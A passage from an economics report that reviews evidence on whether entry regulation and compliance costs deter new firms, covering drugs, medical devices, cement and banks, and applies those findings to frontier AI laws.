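The data also cover few countries and come from different periods. Fisman and Sarria-Allende started with registration data for 77 countries, but only 36 remained after they merged these with the industrial statistics. They observe many industries, but all the variation in regulation comes from those 36 countries. The firm counts are from 1990, the registration rules from 1999 and the American turnover rates from 1963 to 1982. If a country reformed its rules in the 1990s, the analysis would use rules that the firms counted in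 1990 had never faced. Industries already concentrated in 1990 may also have lobbied for the 1999 rules. Fisman and Sarria-Allende tried to rule this out by predicting regulation from countries' legal and political systems. The estimates stayed about the same size, although the one for profit margins was no longer significant.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Igan, Mirzaei and Moore (2018), in *How do Regulations of Entry and Credit Access Relate to Industry Competition?*, studied 28 manufacturing industries in 64 countries from 2004 to 2010. Costly entry rules were associated with higher margins of price over cost in industries with naturally high entry, and with larger firms. Igan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can estimate only relative effects.

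Igan and colleagues take their figures on regulation from the World Bank's Doing Business project, which developed Djankov and colleagues' method into a yearly ranking of countries. In 2020 the bank reported irregular changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and in 2021 it ended the project. The irregularities don't undermine the studies described here, because those editions came out well after the period that Igan and colleagues studied, and Djankov and colleagues collected their 1999 data before the project existed. Studies that use the later rankings should be read with more caution. A government that wants to climb a ranking also has an incentive to simplify the steps that the ranking counts, whether or not those steps hold founders back.

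### What happened when registration became cheap

Reforms offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare the same places before and after the cost falls. In 2005 Portugal began opening one-stop shops where a founder could register a company in about an hour instead of weeks. The shops opened in different places at different times, so places without one yet could serve as a comparison group. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues (2014), in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, estimated that the reform increased the number of start-ups by about 17 percent.

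Mexico introduced fast registration municipality by municipality, starting in 2002. Bruhn (2011), in *License to Sell*, used employment surveys and found about 5 percent more registered businesses in the industries that qualified. Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry Regulation and Business Start-ups*, used social security records and also found an increase of about 5 percent in new firms, most of it in the first 15 months.

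The theory of free entry predicts a temporary surge, because additional firms enter only until the market reaches its new number of firms. The lasting increase in the number of firms can be small. Suppose new firms normally make up 7 percent of an industry each year. If 5 percent more new firms than usual enter for 15 months, the industry ends up with about 0.4 percent more firms, even if none of the additional ones fail.

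These studies confirm that registration costs deter some founders, and they measure the total effect on entry, which the comparisons between industries couldn't do. The additional firms in Portugal were mostly small businesses in farming, construction and retail, and their owners had relatively little education. These firms were less likely to survive their first two years than comparable firms that had entered before the reform. In Mexico, Bruhn found that the new owners were mainly former wage workers, and that owners of unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before.

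This is the kind of firm one should expect, because a cost of €2,000 deters only founders who expect to earn less than that from the business after paying for everything else. Such founders are common among small shops and building firms.

Small and short-lived firms can still affect competition. Bruhn estimated that the incomes of existing business owners in Mexico fell by about 3 percent. But no evidence from either country suggests that registration costs had held back large challengers to the leading companies.

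### What firms of different sizes spend on compliance

Firms register once but comply with other rules for as long as they exist. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures what firms spend on this continuing compliance, starting from the tasks their employees perform. A government-sponsored database describes American occupations as a list of 19,636 tasks. The researchers searched the list for words such as "regulation", checked the matches by hand and identified 829 tasks that involve complying with rules. They scored each task up to 1, depending on how directly it concerns regulation.

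They then averaged the scores within each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks. Compliance officers scored highest, at 0.343, meaning they spend about a third of their time directly on regulation. They then applied these scores to wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. Suppose a firm pays $10 million in wages, including $200,000 to compliance officers and $1 million to managers whose occupation scores 0.05. If nobody else does compliance work, the firm spends $68,600 on compliance through its compliance officers and $50,000 through its managers, or about 1.2 percent of its wages in total.

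The average firm's spending on compliance equaled 1.34 percent of its wages. This matches the ratio used earlier for AI safety rules only by coincidence, since that ratio compared compliance costs with the natural entry cost.

Trebbi and colleagues found that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest firms would. The share was about 1.1 percent at the smallest firms, rose to about 1.7 percent at firms with around 500 employees, and declined among larger firms. In Trebbi and Zhang's later version, published in a finance journal, the share at 500 employees is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest.

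The difference is modest in dollars. At the average wage in the sample, a firm with 500 employees pays about $22 million in wages a year. If it spent the same share on compliance as the smallest firms, it would save about $125,000 a year, or $250 per employee.

The share rises at first because many American rules exempt small firms. Another possible explanation is that inspectors ignore small firms, which then don't bother to comply. To separate these explanations, Trebbi and colleagues looked at how spending on each task responded when federal agencies added requirements and when they hired more regulatory staff. Tasks that respond to requirements accounted for 97 percent of the difference between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees, and enforcement accounted for almost none of it.

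Above 500 employees, economies of scale dominate because a large firm can hire specialists to do the compliance work for everyone. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of the compliance work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

Small firms might have the same regulatory burden but spread it among people whose job titles don't mention it. Trebbi and colleagues checked 14 million job advertisements and found that, within the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills. This makes that explanation less likely, although job advertisements don't capture compliance work that founders do themselves.

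A more important limitation for the question of entry is that the researchers measured only existing firms. A start-up that gave up because of the rules pays no wages, so it doesn't appear in the data. They also left out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which newcomers have to pay and incumbents have already paid. Small firms' low spending is therefore compatible with a high barrier to entry. The inverted U does, however, undermine the common assumption that the compliance burden is always heaviest for the smallest firms.

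### Did regulation slow American entry?

Americans have been starting fewer businesses relative to the number that already exist, and economists disagree about whether regulation is responsible. One argument is that rules can accumulate until they become an obstacle, even if each was worth having. Michael Mandel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), compares rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where one does nothing but a hundred can dam it. The same worry applies to an AI developer that must comply with three state laws and the EU's AI Act.

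Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested this argument with RegData, which uses the text of federal regulations to estimate how much regulation applies to each industry. They compared these estimates with the rates at which new workplaces opened and firms created and eliminated jobs, and found that the growth of federal regulation could not explain the decline in entrepreneurship.

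Goldschlag and Tabarrok's null result could hide a real effect, because RegData, their measure of regulation, contains errors. RegData counts restrictive words, and a law that grants exemptions can add such words too. Trebbi and colleagues compared RegData with their own measure after the Energy Policy Act of 2005 freed oil and gas producers from some environmental rules. Their measure fell, as it should have, while RegData rose. RegData also missed new rules for credit card companies and drug manufacturers, though it registered new rules for hospitals. Random errors of this kind push an estimated effect towards zero.

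Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, reached the opposite conclusion using Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of an industry's firms with the book value of their assets. As Philippon explains in NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, a high Q means that investors expect large profits relative to the cost of entering, so it should attract new firms. It did until the late 1990s, when the number of firms stopped responding to Q.

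In a summary for the Cato Institute, Gutiérrez and Philippon report no broad increase in returns to scale over the previous 20 years, and the changes they did find were unrelated to the drop in entry. They also rejected technological costs as an explanation and concluded that lobbying and regulation were responsible.

An argument by elimination works only if it covers every possible explanation and measures each one soundly. Book values leave out much of what companies spend on software, brands and research, so Q, the ratio of market value to book value, can be high in an industry where a newcomer would have to spend a great deal to catch up. In that case, regulation isn't needed to explain a lack of entry. This problem is especially serious for an industry like AI, where much of a company's value lies in its models and staff.

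*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used another measure of compliance costs. Trebbi and colleagues summarise its result as rising costs contributing to small firms getting smaller and large firms getting bigger. This is compatible with Goldschlag and Tabarrok's finding, because a rule can move business from small firms to large ones without changing the total number of new firms or jobs in the industry.

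It is harder to reconcile with the inverted U, in which the smallest firms spend the least. One possible explanation is that the same compliance cost harms some firms more than others. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (2023), which measures the cost of federal paperwork for individual companies, reports that companies facing more of it invested less, hired fewer people and lobbied more. These effects were strongest among companies that had trouble raising money. A small firm that spends 1 percent of its wage bill on compliance may have to cancel a project, while a large firm that spends 1.5 percent can borrow to cover the cost.

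Trebbi and colleagues also found that compliance costs grew slowly. Compliance accounted for 1.49 percent of American wages in 2002 and 1.59 percent in 2014, and its real cost grew about half as fast as the economy. That increase is too small to explain a general decline in entry through the wage bill alone. If regulation was a major cause of the decline, it must have acted through something this measure omits, such as set-up costs or delays, or through a few heavily regulated industries.

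### From registration fees to frontier models

We can infer almost nothing about frontier AI from the fees themselves. Registering a company in Italy in 1999 cost about $3,900, which is 0.004 percent of a $100 million investment. Even two months of paperwork would not necessarily delay a laboratory that is still raising money and waiting for chips.

The pattern across industries is more useful because it supports the prediction that a given compliance cost deters fewer firms where entry is already expensive. Frontier AI is more expensive to enter than almost any industry in these samples. But registration costs roughly the same for a bakery as for a paper mill, so these studies can't show what happens when the compliance cost grows with the cost of entry, as the cost of safety testing may.

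The average American firm is also a poor guide to compliance costs at a frontier laboratory, which spends far more on computing power relative to wages than an ordinary employer does. If a laboratory paid $500 million in wages and $2 billion for computing, spending 1.7 percent of wages on compliance would come to $8.5 million, or about a third of 1 percent of its combined wage and computing bill. The peak at 500 employees isn't specific to AI either. It reflects American exemptions, most of which don't depend on training compute or on revenue of $500 million.

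The reason for the peak does apply to AI developers. If the heavier duties under the state laws cost $5 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.1 percent from one with $5 billion. The burden relative to revenue would then be highest for challengers that have just become large, and researchers who look only for missing start-ups would overlook them.

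The reforms in Portugal and Mexico are probably most relevant to companies that build applications on other firms' models. Many of these companies are small and cheap to start, so even a few thousand euros could affect whether someone starts one. Their owners may be better educated than the new shopkeepers and builders in Portugal, but many are just as close to breaking even. Frontier developers would be more concerned about a regulator with the power to refuse or delay a model than about any fee, whereas a company registry almost never refuses anyone who fills in the forms.

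## Before-and-after studies of medicines, medical devices and cement

Medicines, medical devices and cement resemble frontier AI more than most industries where economists have studied registration fees. Even without regulation, a newcomer has to spend heavily before selling anything. It also needs official permission for the drug, device or plant itself, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Lawmakers and regulators changed these requirements at known dates, so researchers can compare the same industry before and after each change.

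### The 1962 drug amendments

American drug makers have needed approval for new medicines since 1938. At first the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged only whether a drug was safe, and the company could start selling it if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, which required many more tests. They had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for human trials before giving the drug to anyone. The FDA gained control over advertising claims. The sixty-day rule in effect ended, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Approval took an average of 7 months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967 on.

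Sam Peltzman published the first well-known estimate of the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how introductions followed demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and predicted that they would have stayed near the old level after 1962 under the old law. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

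This method wrongly attributes to the amendments the effects of anything the model leaves out. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) examined the other possible causes.

The FDA first replied that only marginal drugs had disappeared, but Peltzman had already used the judgments of hospitals, state drug panels and the American Medical Association to show that less than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell, from 20 percent for those introduced between 1957 and 1961 to 5.5 percent for those introduced between 1967 and 1971, measured at the end of each period. The share would have fallen much less if the amendments had removed only drugs that hardly anyone needed.

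The FDA's commissioner later argued that researchers had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effect of this depletion from that of regulation, using the number of recent drug introductions to measure depletion. With data up to 1969, Baily found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. This discredits Baily's measure more than the depletion argument, because the number of past discoveries is a poor guide to how many remain.

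Thalidomide complicated every before-and-after comparison. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that doctors and drug companies had become more cautious, and that the number of adventurous new drugs would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". An executive at the drug maker Eli Lilly said that safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and that companies would have adopted many of the new tests anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. If so, the cost of those tests should not be counted as a safety compliance cost.

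### Britain as the comparison

Grabowski and colleagues addressed these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British patients directly, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country by its industry's research spending about five years earlier.

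| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American industry would otherwise have followed the British one, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. This is difference-in-differences applied to ratios. Regressions that allowed for longer development times, or that measured strictness by the FDA's approval times, produced similar estimates, with the amendments multiplying the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. That is more than a third of the total increase over the decade, so other causes were important too.

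Grabowski and colleagues regard this as a minimum because the comparison treats all of the decline in British productivity as unrelated to regulation. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet the American rules. Both would have lowered British productivity. The researchers also looked for a sudden break in British productivity in 1963 and found nothing statistically significant, but their estimate was very imprecise and, taken at face value, implies a drop of about 30 percent.

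A bigger weakness is that the British data begin only in 1960. That leaves two years before the American law changed, too few to show whether the countries had been on parallel trends, and American productivity had already been falling by about 10 percent a year in the 1950s. The gap between the two countries' declines had also mostly closed by the last row of the table. From 1960–61 to 1970–74, productivity fell eightfold in America and almost sevenfold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's stricter 1971 law caused its late fall. If so, the British experience supports their conclusion, since productivity dropped there too once companies had to prove that drugs worked. But Britain may have run out of easy discoveries a few years later than America did.

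The study measures the cost of a new drug, and a rise in that cost is only the first step in the critics' argument. Every drug company could have faced the same increase and kept its market share.

### Small and large drug companies

Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three researchers behind the British comparison, used it again in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), but separated American companies by the size of their research budgets to see which ones bore the cost. The smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had moderate declines, and the sales they gained from reduced competition more than made up for them.

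A large company can gain in this way because it has old drugs to protect. For example, a company might sell $500 million of existing drugs a year and spend $50 million on research. If the amendments make its research 20 percent more expensive, it has to pay another $10 million a year to discover as much as before. But its competitors are introducing fewer drugs, so it keeps customers it would otherwise have lost. If this makes its sales 5 percent higher and it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, it earns another $15 million, which is $5 million more than the added research cost. A small company whose only drug is still in development bears the higher cost but has no sales to protect.

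This is the best evidence from medicines for the critics' view. A safety rule that raised every company's costs apparently left the largest ones better off, even though no rival had to close. The result depends on the assumption that, without the rule, small American companies would have followed the British trend. If they had relied more than other firms on modest variations of existing drugs, a shortage of such ideas would look like an effect of regulation. Research productivity also doesn't measure entry. A small company that discovers fewer drugs may survive, merge or license its discoveries to a larger one, and each outcome affects concentration differently.

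### Going first with a medical device

Medical devices allow finer comparisons, because the FDA regulates some types more strictly than others. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) describes three classes. The maker of a low-risk Class I device registers its facility, which takes less than a month and costs little. The maker of a Class II device must show that it is similar to one already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. A new Class III device needs clinical trials and full approval, which cost $75 million on average. These averages come from a 2010 report by Makower and colleagues.

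When a company is the first to seek approval for a new kind of device, neither it nor the FDA knows exactly what evidence will be enough. In medicines, early entrants tend to have an advantage at the FDA, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes partly to pressure from patients. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007 and found the opposite. In the version published in 2017, pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than later entrants. By Stern's rough calculation, a delay of that length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

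Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. According to Rogers, they fell when the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted, with a drop of roughly 40 percent for newer firms. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about the requirements, and a regulator can reduce that uncertainty without lowering its standards.

Small firms were less likely to pioneer a new kind of device. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* cites Stern's finding that financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 percent rarer among pioneers than among followers. This may be because they can't afford the longer wait, but the gap could also exist without regulation, since inventing a new kind of device is expensive and small firms have less money. Studies have measured the delay well, but not how many small pioneers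 it deterred.

### Moving devices to lighter rules

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved whole device types into a lower class. In 13 cases the agency moved a type, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Many more types went from Class II to Class I in the 1990s, after Congress told the FDA to identify devices that needed less oversight. Rogers compared each type with similar ones that stayed in their class.

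The comparison is more convincing than most on this subject. Affected and unaffected types had followed similar trends for ten years before the change. Manufacturers were unlikely to have planned for its timing, because the FDA had worked on the contact lens decision for about a decade before announcing it. Rogers also tried four comparison groups and got similar results.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, the number of firms bringing their first device of any kind to market rose by 840 to 1,000 percent. The percentage is large because the starting rate was low. It rose from 0.1 new firms per device type per year to about one. Established device makers also entered the affected types at about five times the earlier rate. The number of new devices submitted rose by roughly 1,000 percent among firms with the least experience of the FDA and by 50 percent among those with the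 most.

Some of the increase came from a backlog of products that companies had already finished, or already sold in Europe, and brought to the American market once approval became cheaper. But the increase lasted, and patent filings grew gradually over the following years, as they would if companies had started new research.

Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. Patent data show 50 to 145 percent more new firms, although the estimate from Rogers's preferred comparison was only marginally significant. Established firms did not enter more often. Prices of the medical procedures that use these devices fell by 13 to 20 percent. After moves from Class III to Class II, which also increased entry, procedure prices if anything rose, perhaps because the devices had improved.

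Rogers found no significant increase in injuries or deaths after either kind of change. Reports of harm declined for devices that moved to Class I. The proposed reason is that FDA clearance had protected their makers from many lawsuits, so losing it gave them a stronger motive to make the devices safe. The decline was greatest among large companies, which can't escape a damages award by going bankrupt. The 2025 version of *Regulating the Innovators* keeps the main findings on entry and prices, but reports a decline in severe harm only for mature technologies and in settings where liability is high.

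All of these devices had been on the market for years, and the FDA chose them because they had proved fairly safe. We therefore can't infer from the results what would happen if regulators relaxed the rules for a new and poorly understood product. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European device rules and concluded that the stricter American testing was worth having. The testing made entry slower and more expensive, but doctors and patients also learned from it which devices were good. In their model, American policy was about as strict as it should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

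### Stricter device rules in Europe

The EU tightened its rules with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces the reform to failures such as that of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation requires more clinical evidence and closer supervision of the private bodies that certify devices. It also applies to devices already on the market, after a transition period that the EU has extended several times. Existing manufacturers must therefore pay to keep selling their old products, so researchers have as much reason to look for exit as for missing entry.

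In a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, more than half of device companies reported that they had reduced their product ranges, and 17 percent reported that they had stopped making devices entirely, according to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*. The study, from 2023 and 2024, also covers the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests.

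These are companies' own explanations of their decisions, with no comparison group. Owners closing a struggling business may well blame the regulator. Surveys also have trouble reaching companies that no longer exist, which would understate the regulation's effect. Some of the other surveys come from trade associations that want the law changed. BVMed (2025), the German industry's association, presents its results as evidence that a revision is "urgently needed".

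Germany has lost more than 10,000 device manufacturers since 2014, most of them tiny, according to an industry report covered in Dental Tribune's *Manufacturers and associations call for changes to EU medical device regulation*. The share of turnover held by small companies has dropped from about 75 percent to just over 36 percent. If those numbers are right, the market has become much more concentrated. But the count begins three years before the EU adopted the regulation and seven years before it took effect. Retirements, mergers and the growth of large exporters could all have contributed, and the report's figures don't separate their effects from the regulation's.

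Delays are better documented than exits. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) review the evidence in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* and report a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. They also cite surveys in which manufacturers say they now seek their first approval outside the EU. The fastest-growing parts of the industry, such as digital health and wearable devices, mostly belong to classes with lighter requirements. Azamatov and colleagues infer that the evidence requirements limit which firms can take part in the most regulated segments. That is plausible, but demand for wearables would probably have grown faster than demand for implants under any rules.

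The European record therefore supports the claim that stricter certification drives some small manufacturers out, but it doesn't reliably show how many. A better test may be possible from February 2027, when certifiers will have to meet maximum time limits for each stage of their work and publish how long their assessments take and what they cost.

### The cement plants nobody built

Cement is the strongest challenge to the idea that regulation matters little where entry is already expensive. Plants are expensive to build, and because cement is heavy and cheap, trucking it far is rarely profitable, so most plants compete with only a few others nearby. Stephen Ryan's *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) examines how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected the American industry.

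Regulators usually estimate the cost of such a law by having engineers add up what existing plants will spend on equipment, monitoring and permits. This static estimate takes the number of plants as given, so it cannot include a plant that a company decided not to build.

Ryan inferred the missing costs from how companies behaved. Ryan first estimated how their decisions to open, close or expand a plant depended on local demand and their rivals' capacity, then found the costs that would make those decisions sensible. If a region looks profitable enough for another plant and none appears, entering must cost more than it seems to. Ryan estimated costs separately for the years before and after 1990 and found that the sunk cost of entry had risen significantly.

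A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose two existing plants in a region would each earn $160 million over their lifetimes if no one else entered, but only $90 million each if there were a third. A new plant costs $85 million and would also earn $90 million, so a third company builds one. Now suppose a law adds $10 million to the cost of a new plant and makes each existing plant spend $5 million. A third plant would now cost $95 million, more than it would earn, so nobody builds it. Even after spending the $5 million, each existing plant is $65 million better off than it would have been with a third competitor, and builders in the region pay more for cement. An engineer's estimate of the law's effect on the two plants would include only the $10 million they spent in total.

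Ryan found this pattern in the real industry. The higher cost of entry reduced the combined gains of cement buyers and producers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. A static analysis misses the harm to buyers and wrongly shows existing producers losing, when in fact they gained. The estimated reduction leaves out the value of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the law was a mistake.

The estimate has no comparison group like Britain or the unaffected device types. Anything else that made new plants more expensive after 1990, such as stronger local opposition, would look like an effect of the amendments. Companies also rarely open cement plants, so the estimate of entry costs is based on few events and depends heavily on the model.

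Even so, Ryan's result limits how far we can generalise Fisman and Sarria-Allende's finding that entry regulation distorts industries less when natural barriers are high. Their study measured registration costs, which are trivial next to the price of a factory. High natural entry costs protect an industry from a rule's effects only if complying with the rule costs little by comparison. In the made-up cement region, the law adds about 12 percent to the cost of a new plant, and the third company was close to breaking even.

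### Approval and disclosure

Unlike the FDA's rules, the frontier AI laws in the EU and the three American states let a developer release a model without waiting for a regulator's approval. The doubled cost of a new drug and the tenfold increase in device makers both reflect rules under which a company cannot sell a product until an agency approves it, so using those numbers to estimate the effect of requiring a transparency report would greatly exaggerate it.

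These studies would become more relevant if governments moved towards requiring approval before a model's release. The independent testing proposed in California could have that effect if developers had to pass it before releasing a model. The yearly audit in Illinois is a smaller step, because the outside auditor checks the developer's work but cannot hold back a release.

How an approval system works can matter as much as whether there is one. American companies introduced 233 new compounds between 1957 and 1961, when the FDA reviewed every new drug for safety but approval was automatic unless it objected within sixty days. They introduced 76 between 1967 and 1971, when they also had to prove effectiveness and approval was no longer automatic. Other causes contributed to that fall, but the earlier period shows that companies can introduce many new drugs under a safety review with a deadline.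 A deadline would matter even more for AI, because the 7.2 months that device pioneers lost would use up much of a model's commercial life. A drug company can wait two years because patents protect its product for much longer.

That short life also makes AI developers less likely to gain in the way large drug companies did. Those companies profited because fewer new drugs came along to replace their old ones. An AI developer's current model will soon be outdated whether or not new firms enter, because existing rivals keep releasing better ones. To benefit, the developer would need a more durable advantage, such as long contracts or customers who find it troublesome to switch.

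The findings on experience with the regulator probably apply better to AI. The least experienced device makers gained most when approval became easier, and published guidelines shortened the wait for newer firms. An AI start-up is at a disadvantage if only incumbents know what a regulator or auditor will accept. Disclosure laws reduce this problem somewhat because a newcomer can read the safety frameworks that its larger competitors must publish, whereas a drug company can't normally read a rival's full application.

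Disclosure may still discourage some entrants. Cunningham and Kao (2024) are studying the FDA's June 2019 release of device failure reports that it had previously kept from the public. They compare innovation in the affected device markets with innovation elsewhere, and one mechanism they consider would reduce innovation most among entrants. A start-up with a single AI model might have similar reasons to fear a public incident report, since it has no other products to sell if customers lose confidence in the model.

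## Banks before and after the Dodd-Frank Act

Critics of compliance costs often point to American banks. A new bank, like a new drug, needs a regulator's approval, and very few banks have opened since the financial crisis of 2007–08. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposes stricter rules on banks above certain sizes, such as $10 billion in assets. The timing alone does not show that the new rules stopped people from founding banks.

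*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. None opened in 2012, and the only one in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which serves an Amish community in Pennsylvania. The closest precedent since 1960 was a brief slump in 1993 and 1994, when 28 and 25 banks opened, according to *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015).

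### A decline that began in the 1980s

The total number of banks had been falling for much longer. McCord and colleagues count between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks in the United States from 1960 to 1980, fewer than 7,000 by 2000 and about 6,000 in 2007. By 2013 the number had fallen by another 836, or about 2.5 percent a year, slightly slower than the average decline between 1980 and 2000.

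The earlier decline in the number of banks came from removing rules. For most of American history, banks could not open branches in other states, and some states restricted branches even within their borders. These laws kept the number of banks high by protecting thousands of small local ones. States began to relax them in the 1970s, and Congress lifted most of the remaining limits on interstate branching in 1994. Stronger banks then bought weaker ones. Dodd-Frank can't have caused this consolidation, which began thirty years before it passed.

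The number of banks fell after 2007 mainly because few new ones opened. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks left the industry at about the same rate as before the crisis, although more of them failed and fewer merged. They simulated a more typical rate of entry and found that the number of banks would have fallen by 269 instead of 836. The lack of entry therefore accounts for 567 banks, or about two thirds of the decline.

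This counterfactual measures how much the lack of entry mattered, but it can't explain why so few banks opened.

### A weak economy or new rules

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, suspected that few banks opened after the crisis because interest rates were low, with the federal funds rate close to zero. Low rates hurt new banks more than established ones, which still earn interest on loans they made when rates were higher. A new bank has no such loans, and it keeps about 22 percent of its assets in federal funds, the overnight loans that banks make to each other, compared with 4 percent at small established banks. Its interest margin therefore follows the federal funds rate closely, with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.27 for large banks.

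They estimated the chance that a new bank would open in a given county in a given year, using the federal funds rate and local conditions such as population, income, unemployment and missed debt payments. They also included a variable that switches on in 2010 and stays on, to capture whatever else changed across the country at that time. They could then combine the economy of one year with the switch of another:

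| Economic conditions | Switch for 2010 and later | New banks predicted per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

In their counterfactual, shown in the second row, entry falls by 75 percent with the economy of 2013 but no change in regulation. The version published in 2016 keeps that figure. The estimate ranges from 61 to 86 percent across most of their alternative models.

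In the third row, the switch alone reduces entry by 94 percent. This and the 75 percent reduction from the weak economy add up to more than 100 percent because either could have deterred the same founder. If 100 people would have founded banks in good times, the weak economy discourages 75 of them, and the switch discourages all but one or two of the remaining 25. That remaining 25 percent can't be attributed to regulation, both because the effects overlap and because the switch includes everything else that happened around 2010, such as a greater fear of risk and any special effect of interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich say that regulation on its own could have reduced entry by anything from nothing to 93 percent.

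Every county got the new rules at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to narrow that range. Adams and Gramlich do offer some evidence against one possible cause, a 2009 change by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The FDIC extended from three years to seven the period in which new banks face higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations. The change did not apply to established banks, so they should have kept expanding into new areas if it had been the main problem, but their expansion also collapsed.

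McCord and colleagues suggest that regulation may explain more of the decline in new banks, though they don't estimate how much. They point out that banks' net interest income after the crisis was similar to its level after the 2001 recession and higher than after the 1981–82 recession. Yet many more banks opened in both of those earlier recoveries. They also note that, taken literally, Adams and Gramlich's model predicts almost no new banks even if the economy returns to its 2006 condition.

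That prediction has proved accurate. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 percent in 2023, about its 2006 level, and the operating income of small banks rose, but only nine new banks opened that year, the same number as in the third row of the table. Low interest rates may explain much of the collapse in entry in 2010, but they can't explain why entry was still so low in 2023.

Jones and colleagues think that technology, more than regulation, explains the fall in the number of new banks. Large banks can spread the cost of a good mobile app over millions of customers, and they can serve a town without opening a branch there. In their model of new banks from 1960 to 2023, an increase of one standard deviation in American investment in information technology reduces the expected number of new banks by 88 a year, from 182 to 94. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages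 in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, reduces it by 34, and the same increase in the capital that new banks start with reduces it by 57.

These estimates are fragile. They come from 64 yearly observations, and investment in technology rose through most of the period, so its estimated effect may include the effects of anything else that grew steadily. When Jones and colleagues added the use of digital banking to the model, investment in technology was no longer significant. The Federal Register is also a poor measure of banking rules because it covers the whole economy. Still, the estimates don't suggest that deregulation would lead to a large recovery in the number of new banks. One of the article's figures implies that reducing both regulatory measures by one standard deviation would bring 13 more new banks a year, and another implies five or six.

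### What small banks spend on compliance

New banks begin with about $33 million in assets on average, about 1/300 of Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold. Rules that apply only from that threshold up should hardly matter to their founders. If regulation deterred founders, it probably did so through rules that apply to banks of every size, such as those on mortgages, capital and reporting.

Small banks report spending a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large banks do. In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely compared the dollar amounts that 469 surveyed banks reported spending on compliance in 2014 with the banks' noninterest expenses, which are their running costs apart from the interest they pay.

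| Bank's assets | Average compliance spending | Share of noninterest expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $163,800 | 8.7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | 2.9% |

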